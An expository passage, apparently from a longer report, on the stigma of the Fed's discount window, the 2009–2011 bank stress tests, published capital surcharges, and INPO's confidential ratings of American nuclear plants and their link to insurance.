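Armantier and colleagues measured stigma in the federal funds market, where institutions lend each other money overnight without collateral. If a bank borrows there at 5.6 percent on a day when the discount window charges 5.5, it has paid an extra 10 basis points to avoid the window. They call this premium "realized stigma". It is only a minimum, since the bank might have been willing to pay an extra 50. A bank that borrows at or below the window's rate shows no realized stigma, even if it would have paid much more to avoid the window.

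Earlier researchers had to infer individual loans from payment records. Since April 2014 all but the smallest banks have had to report each transaction to the Fed, so this study could use the actual rates. It covers the ten years to July 2024.

| Period | Share of federal funds that domestic banks bought above the window rate | Same share for small domestic banks | Average premium for all domestic banks, in basis points |
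|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to March 10, 2020 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 14 |
| September 16–17, 2019 | 6.6% | 13.1% | 36 |
| March 11–31, 2020 | 38.0% | 43.1% | 4 |
| July 2022 to March 8, 2023 | 14.6% | 27.2% | 10 |
| March 9 to May 31, 2023 | 12.0% | 34.8% | 22 |
| June 2023 to July 2024 | 19.0% | 48.6% | 13 |

"Small" here means less than $50 billion in assets. On the two days in September 2019, cash was short in the market for loans secured by Treasury securities.

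The last row is surprising. A year after the 2023 crisis, small banks were still buying about half of their federal funds above the window's rate, although theory predicts stigma during a panic, when outsiders are looking for weak banks and private loans are expensive. The banks rarely lacked collateral. During the 2023 crisis, a bank that paid a premium could on average have borrowed 76 percent of the money at the window the same day.

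Those small banks borrowed about $1.3 billion a day at an annual premium averaging 13 basis points, so the premium cost them only about $1.7 million a year. The study's estimate is nearly $500 million, apparently because it applies the full annual premium to each night's borrowing.

In March 2020, the eight largest American banks tried the remedy in the Bayes table by announcing that they had all borrowed from the window to break the stigma. Three days later, domestic banks bought 83 percent of their federal funds at rates above the window rate. The announcement may have needed more time to work. It also had a weakness that isn't in the table, which is that everyone knew the eight banks didn't need the money. A loan to JPMorgan Chase can't disguise a loan to a small bank in Ohio if outsiders can tell the two kinds of borrower apart.

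Armantier and colleagues also checked whether borrowers really were weaker. During the ten years, 0.7 percent of all banks in their sample failed, compared with 0.4 percent of those that borrowed from the window and 2.4 percent of those that had paid a premium to avoid it. Of 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, nine had paid such a premium in the previous 90 days and one had used the window.

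These percentages rest on few failures, and the 2.4 percent probably represents only a handful of banks. The window's loans may also have saved some borrowers that would otherwise have failed. Still, the percentages are hard to reconcile with the theory. Investors should penalize window borrowers only if they are weaker than similar banks that don't borrow, and on these figures they weren't. Armantier and colleagues suggest that the stigma may persist out of habit, because bankers learned before 2003 to avoid the window no matter what and many still do.

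### Objections to measuring stigma by interest rates

Hal Scott, a legal scholar who studies financial crises, doubts that these comparisons measure stigma at all. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he argues that the premiums come from a small and unusual set of loans. From June 2023 to July 2024, banks of all kinds, including foreign ones, bought only 1.6 percent of their federal funds at rates above the window's. Most of the market therefore pays less than the window charges, but that doesn't explain why the small banks paid more.

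Scott also objects that a window loan requires collateral and a federal funds loan doesn't, so a bank might pay 13 basis points more to keep its collateral free for something else. Armantier and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that most of the collateral at the window is hard to use elsewhere. They also found rates above the window's in markets for secured loans, though slightly less often. But their figure for collateral is an average, so some of the banks that paid a premium may still have had a better use for theirs.

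Most banks that need cash borrow instead from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders owned by their members. Scott puts loans from these lenders at about $463 billion in 2026, against $5.2 billion from the discount window. Their rates are typically lower and their other terms may often be better, so banks have reasons besides stigma to prefer them. Brown and Gupta (2026), in *ABA DataBank*, report a survey in which bankers cited convenience as a key consideration and roughly 90 percent of respondents named the Home Loan Banks as their most frequent source of secured loans for daily needs. Low use of the window is therefore poor evidence of stigma, which is why Armantier and colleagues looked at prices.

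Scott's most important objection is that fear of the window does damage only if it stops a bank from borrowing when it needs the loan to survive, and he knows of no study that shows this. A bank that overpays slightly for a loan still gets the money. Silicon Valley Bank did try to borrow before it failed, but its lack of preparation and the rules on collateral stopped it. Other banks borrowed heavily within days.

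That is a fair criticism of the claim that stigma causes bank failures. But a bank that avoids the window in calm times may also neglect to place collateral there, and then it can't borrow quickly when it wants to. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in one day. Stigma could have contributed to the bank's lack of preparation, even if it played no part in the last 24 hours. Scott's examples and the interest rates can't show whether it contributed.

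### Two kinds of loan in March 2023

On March 12, 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed announced a second source of loans, the Bank Term Funding Program. Many banks held safe bonds whose prices had fallen because interest rates had risen. A bank with a bond that had a face value of $100 and a market price of $85 could borrow $85 against it at the discount window, or $100 for up to a year from the new program.

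Liberty Street Economics' *Calming the Panic* (2025) found that the announcement alone raised the shares of distressed banks with large losses on eligible bonds by more than 8 percent over the next two weeks, relative to shares of banks with less to gain. Loans from the window, by contrast, did not change investors' view of how risky the borrowers were.

The same three economists reached a different conclusion about the window a year later. *Does the Stock Market Stigmatize Banks that Borrow from the Fed?* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar, 2026) examines each bank's first loan from either source. In the sample, 33 banks first used the window between March 8 and March 31, 34 first used the new program, and ten used both, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility* (2026). The researchers compared these banks with 207 that used neither, over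 the seven trading days before and after each loan.

They measured how closely each bank's shares moved with portfolios that represented four weaknesses, including uninsured deposits and low capital, rather than only checking whether a borrower's shares fell. An earlier paper, *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run*, calls such measures "balance sheet betas". Each works like the β in the study of enforcement orders, but with the portfolio for one weakness in place of the whole stock market. A rising beta suggests that investors have begun to price the bank according to that weakness.

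At banks that used only the window, two betas (for uninsured deposits and for capital) had risen detectably between the fourth and seventh trading days after the first loan, while no beta changed detectably at banks that used only the new program. The stigma seems to come from using the window rather than from borrowing from the Fed, because the Fed made both kinds of loan and kept the borrowers' names secret for two years in both cases.

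But the difference between the two groups was not statistically decisive. A rise can be detectable in one group but not the other even when chance could easily explain the gap. The groups were also small, and the result for the discount window did not appear in the same researchers' earlier work.

The loans were also secret when the betas rose. Investors might have worked out who was borrowing during those four to seven days, or they might have reacted to the trouble that led the bank to borrow. A bank that accepted $85 when another program offered $100 may have had no eligible bonds left to pledge. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of what investors inferred from the loan from the effect of the bank's reasons for borrowing.

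Scott, by contrast, thinks banks cared about the new program's terms and not about stigma, because they used it heavily even though it came from the Fed. But the program had no history as a last resort, and it was meant to help with losses that many banks shared. A bank that used it admitted to owning bonds that had lost value, which readers of its accounts already knew. Generous terms and low stigma probably worked together, because good terms also attract sound banks, whose presence makes every borrower look better.

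### The reforms of 2026

Several American officials now want banks to use the window, or at least prepare to use it, in ordinary times. At a meeting in Washington on March 3, 2026, Bessent and the Fed's Michelle Bowman proposed changing the liquidity coverage ratio, which makes large banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Bessent said that safe assets had risen from roughly 10 percent of large banks' balance sheets before the 2008 crisis to 25 percent, which left less money for lending.

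Under the proposal, a bank could meet part of its liquidity requirement with what it can borrow at the window against collateral already placed there. For instance, a bank that must hold $100 billion might meet the rule with $80 billion of liquid assets and $20 billion of borrowing capacity. Bessent suggested that regulators could explore basing each bank's limit on how much it had used the window.

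That last idea bears most directly on stigma. A bank can pledge collateral for years and never borrow, so a reward for pledging alone would not change the Bayes calculation. A reward for borrowing would give sound banks a reason to borrow. If the share of sound banks that borrow rose from 5 to 25 percent, the chance that a known borrower is weak would fall from 53 to 18 percent.

Banks might respond by taking small, regular loans that everyone recognizes as a formality. Investors would then ignore these loans and worry about large, unscheduled ones. Proposals that banks regularly test their access have the same limit, but testing would still make a bank less likely to discover in an emergency that its paperwork is incomplete.

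In February the House of Representatives passed the Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act, which calls for a review of how the window operates. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) surveyed banks about which days the window should be open and released the results in May. Jefferson (2026) returned to the subject in September in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on discount window modernization and Treasury market*.

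Better operations would address what Scott thinks went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. The record on stigma is less encouraging, since the Fed has been changing the window for more than 20 years and banks still pay to avoid it. Armantier and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which it was hard to restore a facility's reputation once participants had started avoiding it. They think the Fed may do better with new facilities that lack this stigma, as it did with its 2007 auctions.

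Another proposal would separate sound borrowers from failing ones. First Republic had borrowed from the window under the program for banks in good condition, and it still owed $63.5 billion at the end of March 2023, weeks before it failed. If the Fed lent to failing banks through a different facility, a loan from the ordinary window would be less alarming. The other facility would carry a much worse stigma, although a failing bank has less to lose from that.

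### A chosen loan and an assigned premium

The Bayes calculation also applies to insurance premiums. If an insurer put half of all weak banks and 5 percent of sound ones in its most expensive category, a bank known to be in that category would again have a 53 percent chance of being weak. But unlike a loan, which reveals a choice by the bank's own managers, a premium reveals the government's assessment of the bank.

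A bank can escape the stigma of a loan by not borrowing, and much of the harm that economists attribute to the window comes from this avoidance. Banks overpay for other loans, sell assets cheaply or ask for help too late. They can't avoid insurance that the law makes them buy. Publishing premiums could still frighten depositors, as the lists of 1932 did, but a bank that disliked its published rate would have to reduce its risk, make itself look safer or press the insurer to lower the rate. The 44 basis points that banks paid in 2007 and 2008 are therefore weak evidence of how costly a published premium would be.

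The government also has fewer ways to reduce the stigma of a published premium than that of an emergency loan. The Fed can try to hide needy borrowers among routine ones, and if every bank borrowed on the same terms, outsiders would learn nothing from a loan. Every insured bank already pays for its insurance, but risky banks pay a different rate from safe ones, so outsiders would judge a bank by its rate. An insurer could make the rates less informative only by charging some safe banks the high rate or some risky banks the low one, and then its premiums would no longer reflect risk.

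## Official verdicts published on purpose: stress tests and capital surcharges

Supervisors keep a bank's CAMELS rating secret, yet they publish other judgments of the same bank. Each year the Federal Reserve runs a stress test, which estimates how much every large American bank would lose in a severe recession, and publishes the results for each bank. American and European regulators also publish how much capital each large bank must hold, and they require more from some than from others. Extra capital is expensive, so these requirements are the nearest public equivalent of a risk-based premium.

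### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell how much more the big American banks would lose. On February 10 the government announced that it would test every bank with more than $100 billion in assets. It also promised to buy shares in any bank that turned out to need capital and could not raise it privately. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) recall in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* that some analysts expected the government to nationalize the weakest banks, while others expected a whitewash.

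The 19 banks in the test held about two-thirds of American bank assets. Each estimated its losses and profits over two years in a bad recession, in which the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009, house prices fell another 22 percent and unemployment rose to 8.9 percent. Supervisors challenged the estimates, asked for more confidential data and made their own projections. A bank had a shortfall if its projected capital was lower than supervisors required. For example, a bank that starts with $50 billion of capital, loses $40 billion and earns $20 billion ends with $30 billion. If it needs $36 billion, its shortfall is $6 billion.

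An ordinary examination covers one bank's current condition, and the result is secret. In 2009 supervisors examined all 19 banks at once, on the same assumptions about the future, and published both the method and the results. On May 7 they named ten banks that needed more capital:

| Bank | Shortfall, in billions of dollars | Shortfall as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 | 1.46% |
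| Wells Fargo | 13.7 | 1.07% |
| GMAC | 11.5 | 6.41% |
| Citigroup | 5.5 | 0.30% |
| Regions Financial | 2.5 | 1.76% |
| SunTrust | 2.2 | 1.23% |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 | 1.84% |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 | 0.29% |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 | 0.92% |
| PNC | 0.6 | 0.21% |

The other nine, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, had enough. The ten had until November to fill their gaps, and none used the new program. GMAC, which financed car purchases, took more public money from a separate program for the car industry. Citigroup filled its gap partly by converting shares that the government already owned.

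### What moved the share prices

Peristiani and colleagues ran an event study on 18 of the banks, leaving out GMAC because it had no listed shares. They measured abnormal returns over three days around each of four events. These are the averages, in percent, with larger companies counting for more:

| Event | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without one | Next 50 largest banks, not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
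| Announcement of the test, February 10 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Clarification of its purpose, February 23–25 | 16.8 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Publication of the method, April 24 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Publication of the results, May 7 | 10.1 | −2.2 | −0.3 |

On average, shares in the nine listed banks with shortfalls rose when the government announced that they were short of capital, probably because investors had expected worse. The shortfalls came to about $75 billion, while forecasts had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion. To check this explanation, Peristiani and colleagues used the size of each bank's share price rise in February as a measure of the shortfall investors expected. Once they allowed for that, banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns in May, so the size of the shortfalls was new information to investors.

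The names did not surprise investors. Morgan (2011) points out in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, a plainer account of the study, that shares of the two groups had already diverged in early 2009, before anyone had announced a test. Investors had also worked out much of the bad news before the 1976 leak and before many of the enforcement orders of the early 1990s.

The largest rise came over three days in February, more than two months before the results. During those days the Treasury published the terms on which it would buy shares, and Ben Bernanke told Congress that no bank would pass or fail and that he saw no reason to nationalize one. The annual cost of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, fell by 29 to 45 basis points at the banks with shortfalls, relative to the others. The terms of a share purchase matter mainly to shareholders, so this fall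 probably reflects lenders' relief that the government would not seize the banks.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Peristiani and colleagues estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with the market using prices from mid-2006 to mid-2007, before the crisis. Weak banks' shares probably swung much more by 2009. If a weak bank's shares used to move one for one with financial shares in general but now moved twice as much, a 5 percent rise in financial shares over three days would add 5 points to the bank's apparently abnormal gain. Those 5 points would be an ordinary market movement.

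A larger problem is that the government disclosed the shortfalls and promised to cover them in the same program. Morgan credits the test with calming the panic, but only on the premise that investors panicked because they lacked information. If they mainly feared nationalization, the promise was the main thing that calmed them. The American test therefore shows that a government can safely name weak banks when it has promised to support them, but it provides little evidence about naming them without such a promise.

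### Europe's tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors soon ran similar tests across the European Union. If a bank failed, its own government would have to rescue it, and several governments were struggling to borrow. The fund that euro countries set up in 2010 lent to governments, not directly to banks.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
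| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Who would supply missing capital | The federal government | Each bank's own government | Each bank's own government |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the European stress test in July 2010. That November Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. Other European countries and the International Monetary Fund supplied €67.5 billion, and Ireland supplied the rest. In the test, supervisors had applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, not to the much larger amounts they planned to keep until repayment, which meant assuming that no European government would default. They could hardly have assumed otherwise without publicly suggesting that their own governments might not repay their debts.

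The second test, in July 2011, disclosed far more about each bank's bond holdings. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed easily, with a projected capital ratio more than twice the requirement. But in October it lost its short-term funding, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to break it up and guarantee its debts. The test had measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but not whether their lenders might withdraw their funding.

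Harsher assumptions alone do not explain why investors believed the American results. American unemployment averaged about 9.3 percent in 2009, worse than in the test's bad scenario. The American economy also began to recover that summer while Europe's debt crisis was getting worse, so the two places differed in more than who would pay. Still, a European supervisor who found a large capital shortfall at a bank had to ask whether the bank's government could cover it, while American supervisors already knew that theirs could.

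### Why a government that can pay can reveal more

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) builds a model around this difference. "Lemons" are bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from lemons offer low prices, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, lenders who can't identify the weak banks demand high interest from every bank, and sound banks stop borrowing and lending. A government can fix this by publishing what it knows about each bank, but this may start runs on the weak ones.

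According to *Runs versus Lemons*, a government that can afford to protect weak banks can risk more disclosure. In the model, this government can even end up spending less than a poorer one, because once lenders know which banks are sound, those banks can raise money privately and the government has to help only the rest. The unused program of 2009 fits this account, although by then the American government had already invested around $200 billion in banks.

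Disclosure can also do harm without a run, by stopping weak banks from sharing risk with strong ones. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) analyze this problem, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect, in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In a simple example, ten banks each own an asset whose value next month is uncertain, and a bank fails if it has less than $1 then. A bank can remove the uncertainty by selling its asset today for what investors expect it to be worth. Six banks have assets worth $1.20 on average, and four have assets worth $0.80 on average.

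If investors can't tell the banks apart, they pay the average price, $1.04, and all ten banks are safe. The strong banks accept this price because keeping the asset might leave them with less than $1. If the regulator publishes each asset's quality, the four weak banks can sell theirs for only $0.80 and can no longer protect themselves.

Now let values fall to $1.10 and $0.70. The average is $0.94, so under secrecy nobody can sell for $1. Full disclosure rescues the six strong banks, but a regulator can do better by announcing that eight banks have passed, the six strong ones and two of the weak. Their assets are worth exactly $1 on average:

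$$\frac{6 \times 1.10 + 2 \times 0.70}{8} = 1.00$$

All eight can sell, and only two are left out. An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper reached the same general conclusion, that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and something in bad times. The published version adds that the best rule is sometimes more complicated than a single pass mark.

The eight banks are safe only while investors believe the regulator let through two weak banks and not four. Many investors did not trust Europe's supervisors that far in 2010. The strong banks also pay for the rescue, since they sell assets worth $1.10 for $1. Risk-based premiums are supposed to remove this cross-subsidy, which here keeps two weak banks in business. Whether that is worth the cost depends on why they are weak. Sharing the risk is a kind of insurance if they were unlucky, but it encourages more recklessness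 if they were reckless and expect the same treatment next time.

Itay Goldstein and the accounting scholar Haresh Sapra give similar advice in Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*. They support the tests but warn that detailed disclosure could harm individual banks while making the whole system more stable.

### Capital charges that anyone can look up

After 2009 the Federal Reserve made the tests regular. From 2011 it could object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks because the bank's test results were too weak or because it disliked how the bank managed its capital. The second kind of objection came close to publishing an examiner's opinion of the managers. In March 2014 the Fed rejected Citigroup's plan over its capital management, although the bank had enough capital in the test. Citigroup's shares fell about 5 percent the next day, and no run followed. The law firm Sullivan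 & Cromwell (2025) records that the Fed largely dropped objections to capital management in 2019 and stopped objecting over test results in 2020.

Since then it has turned each bank's result into a capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Releases Results of Stress Tests* gives the calculation:

$$\text{buffer} = \max\,(2.5\%,\; \text{largest fall in capital ratio} + \text{planned dividends})$$

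A bank's capital ratio is its shareholders' capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. If the ratio falls from 12 to 8.7 percent in the test and four quarters of dividends come to 0.4 percent of those assets, the bank's buffer is 3.3 plus 0.4, or 3.7 percent. The bank adds this to the 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank, and a very large bank also adds a surcharge. With a surcharge of 1.5 percent, the total is 9.7 percent, or $48.5 billion for a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls below the total has to limit its dividends and bonuses.

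Anyone can compare these figures, and a bank that disagrees with its own figure can ask the Fed to reconsider. The Fed lowered Morgan Stanley's figure in September 2025. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, supported the decision and hoped the Fed would be equally willing to raise buffers that were too low. A bank with a secret rating can appeal too, but outsiders never learn whether supervisors grant too many appeals.

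The European Central Bank (ECB) goes further by publishing a capital requirement that gives clues to a bank's secret score. It reviews each large euro-area bank every year, including its management, and scores it from 1 to 4. It then sets the requirement to cover risks that the general rules miss, and since January 2020 it has published this requirement for individual banks. The FDIC hides a bank's premium category to protect its rating, but the ECB accepts that readers will guess at the score. Many banks had already told investors their requirement before the ECB's first list, so the calm that followed is weak evidence that publication is safe.

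Markets respond to American stress tests. Averaging the price moves can hide this, because a 4 percent rise in one bank's shares and a 4 percent fall in another's average to zero. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner therefore measured the size of each move and ignored its direction. They found unusually large price moves and heavy trading around the disclosures, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no sign that outside analysts had stopped doing their own research.

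Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) compared several asset prices and concluded that investors valued stress test results partly as a guide to future dividends and partly as evidence of a bank's resilience. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* measured how much credit rating agencies disagreed about a bank, and found that they disagreed less after American results were released between 2009 and 2019. Heitz and Wheeler describe the wider research on American and European announcements as mixed.

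None of this is evidence of stigma severe enough to bring down a bank. But stress tests rely mostly on models and data, and supervisors know from the start that they will publish the results. Publishing an examiner's private view that a chief executive ignores warnings would reveal a different kind of information.

### The two messages of a surcharge

The surcharge on very large banks comes from an international agreement reached after the 2008 crisis. Bank supervisors score each bank on its size, its links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. A score of 130, or roughly 1.3 percent of the world total on these measures, brings a surcharge of 1 percentage point of capital. Each further 100 points generally adds half a percentage point. Every November the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators,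 publishes the names of these "global systemically important banks" and the surcharge each faces.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. A careful bank can therefore face a higher surcharge than a reckless one. Investors may also assume that governments would not let any bank on the list fail. Lenders would then accept lower interest from those banks, so being listed would save the banks money.

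Suppose, for instance, that a bank must hold $20 billion more capital, at an extra cost of 5 percent, or $1 billion a year. If lenders charge it 0.1 percentage points less on $800 billion of debt because of its label, the bank saves $800 million a year. That subsidy offsets four-fifths of the cost of the extra capital.

Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, looked for both effects in the share prices of the 300 largest banks from 52 countries. They studied 12 events that revealed new rules or which banks the rules would cover. The rules lowered the value of the banks they covered, but official designation as systemically important partly offset the loss. SFI (2015), a summary from the Swiss Finance Institute, describes the stronger too-big-to-fail status as a likely unintended consequence of the rules.

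As in 2009, investors' expectations complicate the result, because a bank's shares could also rise on the day of its designation if investors had feared a higher surcharge. But the stress test gives some support to the guarantee explanation. Soon after Bernanke's reassurance in February 2009, shares of the 50 largest untested banks began to fall behind those of the tested ones. Peristiani and colleagues suggest investors noticed that nobody had made a commitment to those 50, though investors were also worried about losses on commercial property.

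*Too-Big-to-Fail Banking in Europe* (2023), which drew on fieldwork and credit ratings, found that markets still expected European governments to support their largest banks.

A published surcharge can thus have the opposite effect from stigma, giving lenders less reason to leave. Shareholders pay for the extra capital, while lenders are protected by it and by any rescue they expect. But lenders may also stop monitoring the bank. A regulator could weaken the suggestion of a rescue by basing the surcharge on how likely the bank is to fail, but it would then be publishing something much closer to a CAMELS rating.

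### How much of the test to reveal

Banks have long complained that the Fed published their stress test results without showing enough of how it reached them. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed for more openness and a larger say in the test. The FDIC, by contrast, publishes its formula for deposit insurance premiums but keeps each bank's result secret.

In late 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited public comment on the models themselves. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objected that disclosure would help banks game the test. If two types of loan would each lose 6 percent, but the model predicts 4 percent for the first and 6 percent for the second, a bank can replace $10 billion of the second type with the first. This lowers its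 projected losses by $200 million without making it any safer.

Leitner (2023) shows in a theoretical model that keeping the test secret deters gaming but can also deter useful investment, because a bank that doesn't know how the regulator will judge a loan may decide not to make it. If the regulator can choose the pass mark and is unsure enough about the banks, it does better to reveal the test and set a higher pass mark to allow for gaming.

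In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new buffers. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because the frozen buffers were out of date. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes on September 30 by six votes to one. The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models.

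From 2028 the Fed will also base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. It expects this and the other changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on the total, according to Bao's (2026) Chinese report on the vote. Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test. All the large banks had passed in 2026 and then paid out record sums to shareholders. They may have passed because they are strong or because the test is easy, and outsiders who can see the models will be better able to tell which.

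Averaging two years of test results makes the capital requirement less revealing of a bank's current condition. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one year's test and 5 in the next, the second year's buffer will reflect a fall of 4. For a year, the requirement will make a worsening bank look stronger than it is and a recovering bank look weaker. Readers who want the Fed's latest judgment will have to look up the test result instead.

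## Nuclear plants: a secret rating that affects insurance beside a public one

Two bodies evaluate every American nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, publishes most of what its inspectors find. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit created and funded by the industry, grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and keeps the grade secret. The plants' insurer charges less for those with top INPO grades. Its premiums therefore depend partly on confidential ratings, as the FDIC's do, but unlike the FDIC, it belongs to the companies it insures.

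### How INPO grades a plant

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, stricter than the law's, and by December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has always been a member. INPO now has 22 members, and their chief executives fill most of its board.

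In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's inspections because it wanted to know whether oil companies should copy them. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more writing and reviewing its report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other nuclear companies. The team looked at the equipment, watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how managers dealt with problems. INPO has since added smaller visits between the full reviews and sends bigger teams to weaker plants.

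Each year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade of every site. In 2011 about 40 percent of the grades were 1, another 40 to 50 percent were 2, and 10 to 15 percent were 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it immediately. A 5 means the plant has to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. In 2011, that was about 26 of 66 sites. Diners could work out that the remaining 40 or so had a 2 or worse, but not which of them had a 4, so INPO allows some unraveling but stops it before it exposes the worst plants.

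### What the grade does to a premium

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It pays for damage to a member's plant, cleanup of radioactive contamination on the site and replacement electricity while a damaged reactor is out of service. INPO confirms that its evaluations affect members' insurance rates, and it gives NEIL copies of its reports on the members' instructions. The National Commission also found that sites with top grades paid lower premiums, but it reported that NEIL's staff read the grades at INPO's office and took no copies. The two accounts may differ because NEIL receives the written reports but not the numerical grades, or because the practice has changed.

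Neither account gives the size of the discount, but some of NEIL's policies are in the NRC's public records. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, paid $1,323,600 for a year's basic property cover under NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) and $4,785,000 under the 2014 policy of the same name. A worse grade, broader cover or heavy losses at other plants could have contributed to the increase. Without a pricing formula like the one the FDIC publishes, an outsider can't work out the plant's grade from its premium.

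The discount is probably too small to explain why owners listen to INPO. The South Texas plant generates roughly 20 million megawatt-hours a year, which would earn about $800 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Its whole 2014 premium was about 0.6 percent of that, and even a 25 percent discount would have saved only $1.2 million.

Losing the insurance would be far worse. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO or, if they have left, to tell NEIL and show how they will get equivalent oversight. When the National Commission reported, no owner had ever left INPO, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss canceling the insurance of any that did. The NRC requires owners to carry property insurance, normally $1.06 billion for each site. An owner that INPO suspended could therefore lose its insurance and then have trouble keeping its license.

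NEIL's members also have a financial interest in one another's safety. If NEIL runs short of money, it can demand an extra payment, which the 2014 policy capped at ten times the annual premium. South Texas could have owed as much as $47.85 million because of an accident somewhere else. As of June 2025, NEIL had never demanded such a payment, according to a Business Wire notice from the rating firm AM Best.

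### The case for secrecy and its cost to the public

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) gives INPO's reasons for keeping its reports confidential. INPO officials expected plant workers to say less if the reports became public, and a utility under public criticism to become defensive and aim only to comply with the law. INPO compares plants with a standard of excellence, so its reports list shortcomings even at plants that break no rules, and newspaper readers could mistake these for dangers. Finally, publication would make INPO look like a second regulator.

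These are arguments from candor and stigma. The argument from runs hardly applies, because a nuclear plant has no depositors.

Secrecy also suits the industry for less admirable reasons. Members are supposed to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits, and a utility with a bad grade avoids embarrassment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes safety at nuclear plants, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it. Publishing the grades would let outsiders compare them with each plant's later record.

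GAO found that the private system had also reduced what the public learned from the regulator. The NRC was issuing about 90 safety notices a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. One of the unissued notices would have described incorrectly set relief valves at three plants. INPO's warnings reached the plants but not the public, because its reports are confidential. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already reported the same problem.

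INPO's work had also replaced some government inspections. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. It then cut the number to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar, more comprehensive evaluations. By 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

The NRC's inspectors see INPO's secret reports. Under rules from 1990, the inspectors stationed at each plant had to read them and check that the utility had reported any serious safety problem. But they could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. The ban on keeping copies protected the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only records that an agency holds.

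### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

The NRC did hold copies of another kind of INPO report, which analyzed accidents and equipment failures so that other plants could avoid them. INPO had supplied these voluntarily, on condition that the NRC not release them without its consent. Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information. (Bank examination reports have an exemption of their own.)

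Under the test that courts then used, commercial information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would seriously harm the provider's competitive position. According to the case brief *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*, the trial judge sided with the NRC, but an appeals panel sent the case back because it saw too little evidence that the NRC would lose access to the reports. After the judge sided with the NRC again, a panel asked for findings on whether publication would make the reports worse.

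A court was about to hear evidence on this question of candor, but the full appeals court took over the case and decided it in August 1992 without needing to answer it. Under the new rule, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the exemption protects any commercial or financial information that a company voluntarily gives the government and would not customarily release to the public. INPO no longer had to prove that publication would do harm. The decision is therefore good evidence of what the law allowed, but it doesn't show that INPO was right about candor.

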